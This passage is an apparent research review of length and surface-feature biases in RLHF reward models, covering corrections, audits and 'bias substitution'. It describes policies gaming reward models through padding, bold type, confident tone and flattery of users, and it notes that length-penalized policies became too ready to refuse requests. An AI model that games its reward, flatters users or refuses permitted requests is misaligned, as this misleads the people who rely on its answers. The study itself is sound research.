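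This seems to conflict with the earlier result that balancing lengths lowered accuracy, mainly because the two results come from different tests. Singhal and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, which have the same length imbalance as the training pairs, so a preference for length helps. RewardBench includes difficult pairs on which Kim and Seo found that this preference lowers accuracy.

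The correction also improved policies. Huang and colleagues had reward models score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 23.9% to 41.0% with the original scores and to 50.5% with the corrected ones, so the length bias had limited the gain. But the average over eight standard tests with right answers, including mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 62.7% for the starting model to 60.9% with the original scores and 61.8% with the corrected ones.

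### Larger models and better data

To check whether their reward models were simply too small, Singhal and colleagues trained one from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Accuracy rose to 81.2%, apparently on RLCD, where the smaller model had scored 80%. They concluded that size wasn't the main obstacle. But they didn't report how strongly the larger model's scores correlated with length, so the test doesn't show whether a bigger model relies less on length.

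Cleaner data didn't remove the correlation either. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained reward models on 80,000 curated pairs from Skywork, a developer of open reward models. The preferred answers are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). The scores of an ordinary reward model trained on these pairs still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on RM-Bench, another test set.

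Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual training method tends to teach reward models that longer is better even when the data don't favor it. That may be right, but a few very long rejected answers could raise the average length of rejected answers even if the preferred answer was longer in most pairs. They also built the reward model from a Llama model that had already been through post-training, which may have given it a preference for detailed answers.

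Their own method adds a small classifier trained to predict which of two answers is longer from the reward model's internal representation of them. The reward model is penalized when the classifier succeeds, and training alternates between the two. Unlike ODIN, which only removes a linear correlation, this can in principle remove any information about which answer is longer. In practice, the correlation with length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, though that was the lowest of the methods they compared.

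PPO with this reward model nevertheless worked well. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it produced a policy that beat the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons while writing 679 tokens to the baseline's 754. Average accuracy on nine tests rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, compared with 63.3% for a policy trained with Skywork's released reward model. But more than three quarters of the rise came from one trivia test, where the score rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. PPO on 20,000 general prompts can hardly have taught the model that many facts, so most of that gain probably comes from a change in how it phrases its answers.

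*PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic dataset for post-training, offers less direct evidence of progress. On 5,000 prompts with five answers each, the reward model scored the longest answer highest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice and 100% for a reward based only on length. The chosen answers averaged 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the overall correlation between score and length was 0.31. *PIKA*'s conclusion that length isn't the dominant factor in these choices is fair, but length still has some influence.

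### What current reward models do with long answers

Fein and colleagues conducted the most detailed audit of recent reward models, and their padding experiment with grade-school mathematics showed that several newer models penalize long answers. Three of their five models belong to Skywork-Reward-V2, whose 8-billion-parameter Llama version led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they wrote. The middle columns of the table show how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, first when the correct solution was concise and then when it was padded. The last column shows the average correlation among 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt.

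| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Length correlation on RewardBench 2 | Concise solution | Padded solution | Length correlation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 26.4% | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 69.8% | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.09 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 85.4% | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.07 |
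| Skywork V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.13 |

On RewardBench 2, the more accurate a model is, the less its score rises with length, without exception. Size seems to matter too. The two Qwen3 models share a training pipeline, and the larger one's score correlates clearly less with length (0.30 against 0.47). But there are only five models, and both columns come from the same benchmark. The correlations for the four newer models average 0.35, no lower than the 0.29 that Huang and colleagues found on the original RewardBench in 2024.

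Correlations between length and reward across a whole benchmark can mislead, because some questions need longer answers than others. Suppose two answers about boiling an egg have 10 and 50 words and score 2.0 and 1.8, while two weekly meal plans have 300 and 400 words and score 4.0 and 3.8. Across all four, longer answers tend to score much higher, yet the shorter answer to each question scores higher. Reward models never learn to compare answers to different questions, so the score gap between the egg answers and the meal plans is arbitrary and has no effect on the policy.

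Within a prompt, the correlations in the table run from −0.06 to 0.17, while Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72. Length accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores here, compared with roughly 30% to 50% in their study. Better reward models can't be the whole reason for the drop, because even the old DeBERTa model has a correlation of only 0.17. The answers also differ, since Fein and colleagues apparently took theirs from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose longest answers may often have gone off track.

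The post-hoc correction can reduce the correlation with length across prompts without reducing it within a prompt. In the invented example, a line fitted through all four answers rises by about 0.6 for every 100 words. Subtracting it widens the longer meal plan's deficit against the shorter one from 0.2 to 0.8. When Fein and colleagues applied the correction by Huang and colleagues to the five reward models, the average strength of the correlation across prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within a prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now favored shorter answers.

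Padding a correct solution can make a reward model less likely to rank it first, a problem that neither correlation shows. AllenAI's model ranked the correct solution first 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was padded. Skywork's Llama model lost 7.5 points from padding even though its scores rise with length on both other measures. This is possible because the extra words in an ordinary long answer often add something, whereas padding doesn't.

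This fault can be at least partly fixed without retraining. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal representation that separates padded solutions from concise ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. AllenAI's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% on padded solutions and hardly changed on concise ones. But DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the level of guessing. The average strength of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

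So reward models can learn from preferences without relying on length as heavily as Singhal and colleagues found. Giving length the right weight is still difficult, and a reward model's overall correlation with length may not reveal when it gets that weight wrong.

### Benchmark accuracy and the gain after RLHF

A reward model that picks the better answer more often may not train a better policy, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while the policy also responds to how much higher it scores. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies. For example, doubling every score changes no ranking but has the same effect on training as halving the KL coefficient β.

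Suppose one reward model scores a wrong answer 0, a clear right answer 1 and a padded copy of the right answer 1.1, while another scores them 0, 1 and 3. Both models do equally well on any test that checks only the order of the scores. But if β = 0.5 and the SFT model is equally likely to write all three answers, the exact solution to the RLHF objective makes the padded answer 1.2 times as likely as the clear one under the first reward model and 55 times as likely under the second.

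In these experiments, a reward model's accuracy was only a rough guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. On Stack, Singhal and colleagues' balanced reward model was 8 points less accurate than the original but trained a better policy. On RLCD, random pairing left accuracy at 80%, but the policy got worse. Kim and Seo's handwritten formula also did better in training than its accuracy would suggest. *PIKA* compared Skywork's Llama model with ArmoRM, an older reward model, and the resulting policies had length-controlled win rates of 31.0% and 29.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

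Accuracy still matters, though. StarlingRM-34B, the most accurate reward model in Kim and Seo's comparison, also had the highest AlpacaEval win rates, and the more accurate of Wang and colleagues' two reward models trained the better policy. Fein and colleagues cite a finding by Malik and colleagues, who developed RewardBench 2, that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy come from the same base model. A leaderboard that ranks reward models on a fixed set of answers can't measure that effect.

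A developer choosing between two reward models should therefore test them on answers from the policy they will train. Picking the best of 16 or 64 samples with each model takes little compute, and comparing the lengths of the chosen answers with the average for the same prompt shows whether each model favors longer or shorter answers. A short training run is a stronger test, because it also shows what the policy does with lengths and styles that the SFT model rarely produced.

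## Whether removing length leaves quality or another shortcut

A gain that survives length control, like Qwen3-8B's under GR³, could still come from another surface feature, such as bold type, a confident tone or flattery of the user. There is strong evidence that reward models give higher scores to responses with these features. There is weaker evidence that policies produce more of them once length no longer raises the reward, because it comes mostly from one small experiment.

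### Bold type, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested formatting separately from content in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took answers that contained a feature such as bold type and removed only that feature. GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models then chose between the two versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. A judge that ignored the feature would pick each version half the time. The table shows how often five of the seven judges picked the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

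| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 85% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 30.5% |

Bold type can help a reader find the main point, so a model shouldn't necessarily pick the bolded answer only 50% of the time. But a model that picks it 98% of the time is very unlikely to be distinguishing helpful bolding from unhelpful bolding. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers people preferred in Chatbot Arena votes also had more bold type and lists, though GPT-4's preference for these features was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, which voters did not.

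The last two rows of the table show FsfairX and OffsetBias, which is FsfairX retrained on data meant to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. After the retraining, the preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues deleted every example with bold type or lists from a public preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. When the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs), the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. Adding pairs with bold type, at 0.7% of the data, raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

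DPO then made Llama-3-8B use more bold type and lists, even with a reward model whose training data contained neither. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers increased both more than a single round of DPO did. These rewards also measured quality to some degree, so the runs show that policies exploit formatting, but not how much formatting alone could raise win rates. Training a policy only to use bold type and lists would show that, as Singhal and colleagues' length-only run did for length.

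A method similar to ODIN's for length can remove a reward model's preference for formatting. Adding a second head for bold type and lists reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy on RewardBench. These results come from fixed pairs of answers, and a policy trained on the corrected reward might still learn to exploit another feature.

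### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

A model's preference for lists is easier to defend if users like lists too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's on length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. It used the rewriting method from *RATE* to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on Skywork's data and three LLM judges chose between the same answers.

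List formatting was the smallest problem. The reward models picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, and the models disagreed with the majority vote on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they did worse than chance, disagreeing with the majority on more than half of pairs.

The reward models picked the flattering answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with people on about 40% of individual pairs. Random picks would disagree on 50%, so the reward models were only slightly better than chance at predicting when people would prefer the flattering answer. The LLM judges picked the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A policy that learned to flatter would therefore gain more with an LLM judge than with users, and length control wouldn't remove that gain.

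As with length, a modest pattern in the training data became a strong preference. In 2,500 examples from Skywork's data, when only one of the two answers was structured, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred just 54.4% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct each bias by adding pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to show that bias. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which they attribute to overcorrection. With 100 human-judged pairs per feature, these small increases could be chance. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the improvements or the possible damage.

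### What the 2026 audit found besides length

Fein and colleagues found several of these problems in the five reward models they audited for length. To measure the preference for confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

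A reward model could reasonably prefer confidence in correct answers and doubt in wrong ones. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer and checking whether the label a model preferred matched its ability to get the question right. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for the oldest, DeBERTa.

Reward models favored a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they could answer correctly without a hint. AllenAI's model, which is far more accurate than DeBERTa, did so 58% of the time. The models also favored answers in certain positions in a list, and their scores rose or fell slightly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

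The correction Fein and colleagues used for padding also reduced the bias against hedging and, in most models, position bias. It didn't work for sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. They tested only reward models, so their results don't show which of these biases a policy trained with those models would learn.

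### Moving a bias instead of removing it

Lamparth and colleagues argue that these biases can't be corrected one at a time because of what they call bias substitution. If a reward model gives bonuses for both length and confidence, removing the length bonus leaves the confidence bonus in place, and the policy may then gain most by sounding confident.

To identify it, they compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward, asking whether true quality changed and whether any surface feature other than the corrected one changed. The combinations give these outcomes:

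| True quality | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Penalizing length is likely to favor confident-sounding answers. In the soft-boiled egg example, a model might answer "About six minutes, though a large egg straight from the fridge may need seven." The second half is useful, but it makes the answer longer, and many reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. A length penalty adds to the pressure on the policy to drop it.

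Length is also linked to flattery, though the direction varies. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that pushing for shorter answers could favor agreement. They also cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit either flattery or wordiness became worse on both.

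### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To see whether substitution happens during RLHF, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general chat prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, the most accurate in the audit, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each penalty, with different random seeds.

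They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, where a model answers trivia questions in its own words, and had each policy state how likely its answer was to be right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last row shows how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
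| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the stronger penalty, answers got shorter as intended, but the policy got many more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, as the chance that a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. MMLU accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

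In the control runs, which had no penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the harm came from the penalty and not from RLHF itself.

It is harder to say whether this is substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. If the rise in confidence is too small to matter, the same result is an overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues also measured confidence on trivia questions, not on the chat prompts where the policy earned its reward. They expect that the reward model gave confident answers higher scores on those prompts, but they didn't test it. Dropping hedges also wouldn't by itself explain why the policy answered fewer questions correctly.

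The penalty was also blunt. At 8 points per 100 tokens, an answer 50 tokens longer has to score 4 points higher to offset the penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 4-point lead means a 98% chance of being preferred, so the penalty can cancel out a nearly certain judgment that the longer answer is better. GR³ and QGLAS penalize good answers much less.

RLHF without a length penalty had added only 12 tokens, so there was little length to remove. The weaker penalty brought answers back to about their starting length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were within the margin of error. Only the stronger penalty did clear harm, and it made answers 11% shorter than before training. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the 95% interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

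The experiment shows that a crude length penalty can do damage that common checks miss. It doesn't show that gentler methods do the same. It also didn't measure a win rate, so it can't show how much of a helpfulness gain comes from other shortcuts.

Miao and colleagues offer some support from larger models. They applied a similar penalty with PPO to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the win rate still declined late in training. The penalized policies had become too ready to refuse requests, though the evidence for this consists of examples, without a measured comparison with unpenalized policies.

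### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, most of which other models wrote. This can show that the score no longer rises with length, but not what the policy will do, because that also depends on which features occur together in the policy's own answers.

Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's quality, length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations, and the correction removes length from the sum. Two developers apply this corrected reward to different starting models:

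- In model A's answers, length has nothing to do with confidence, and longer answers are slightly worse (a correlation of −0.2 with quality).
- In model B's answers, longer answers hedge more (a correlation of −0.5 with confidence) and are slightly better (0.2 with quality).

In both, confidence and quality are unrelated. If the features follow bell curves and β is 1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward. For model B's confidence, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under the original reward and 1 under the corrected one. The other values follow in the same way:

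| Average after training | Model A, original | Model A, corrected | Model B, original | Model B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Confidence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The correction lowers length by 1 in both models. In model A, it also raises quality and leaves confidence unchanged, which is a success. In model B, it lowers quality and raises confidence, which is harmful substitution. Model B's confidence rises because the length bonus had kept it low by encouraging long, hedged answers.

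Both developers used the same reward model, correction and test set, so every score computed on that test set is the same for both, even a score that uses the true quality of each answer. To distinguish the cases, they have to sample answers from the policies trained with and without the correction and compare the answers' average confidence and quality.

Lamparth and colleagues prove the general version. They construct four starting models and apply the same correction to each. The test results are identical, but the correction succeeds for one model, succeeds with a side effect for another, leads to substitution in the third and overcorrects the fourth. The proof shows that a fixed test set can fail in this way, not that it usually does. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If model B had written the test answers in the example, they would have shown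 the link between length and hedging, and its developer could have predicted the outcome.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections by having five reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, with and without the correction. The answers came from the starting model, a small Llama. The post-hoc correction by Huang and colleagues nearly eliminates the correlation between reward and length across prompts. But for two of the five reward models, the answers picked with it had a length-controlled win rate significantly below 50% against those picked without it. With AllenAI's reward model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

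The correction by Fein and colleagues raised the length-controlled win rate to between 51.5% and 54.4% for four reward models and lowered it to 46.2% for AllenAI's. Most of these effects are small. Since the check didn't track other surface features, it can't show whether the failures came from overcorrecting for length or from replacing it with another shortcut.

### Thirty published corrections

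Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning, most of them about length. None reported how quality and other surface features change when a policy trains on the corrected reward, which is the evidence needed to show that a correction worked.

- In five of the papers, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 check.
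- Another twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a side effect.
- The remaining thirteen didn't isolate how the correction changed a policy's quality.

No paper measured whether penalizing length made the policy's answers more confident, although confidence is one of the features most likely to change.

ODIN is among the twelve because Chen and colleagues didn't track confidence or flattery. According to the survey, a later group rebuilt ODIN on the WebGPT data and found that the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%. Its answers were about a fifth shorter, which suggests that it matched the ordinary policy's quality in fewer words.

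The survey's standard is very strict, because a correction counts as a clean success only if no other surface feature changes, and no one can measure every feature. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a developer can at most rule out substitution among the features it measured. They recommend tracking length, confidence and flattery, and testing each correction on at least two starting models from different families. A correction that improves answers but also makes them slightly more confident may still be worthwhile. The twelve papers with better policies therefore remain evidence that the corrections helped, although a judge biased toward confidence or formatting could have inflated the improvement.

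The survey doesn't cover GR³ or QGLAS, but testing them for other shortcuts wouldn't require any new training. Researchers could count the lists, bold passages and hedges in Qwen3-8B's answers before and after GR³, then strip the formatting from both sets and have people and an LLM judge compare the answers again. If most of the 15.6-point gain on Arena-Hard-Auto remained, formatting couldn't explain most of it. Confidence is harder to strip out, but a trivia test like the one above would show whether the policy had become more confident without being right more often.
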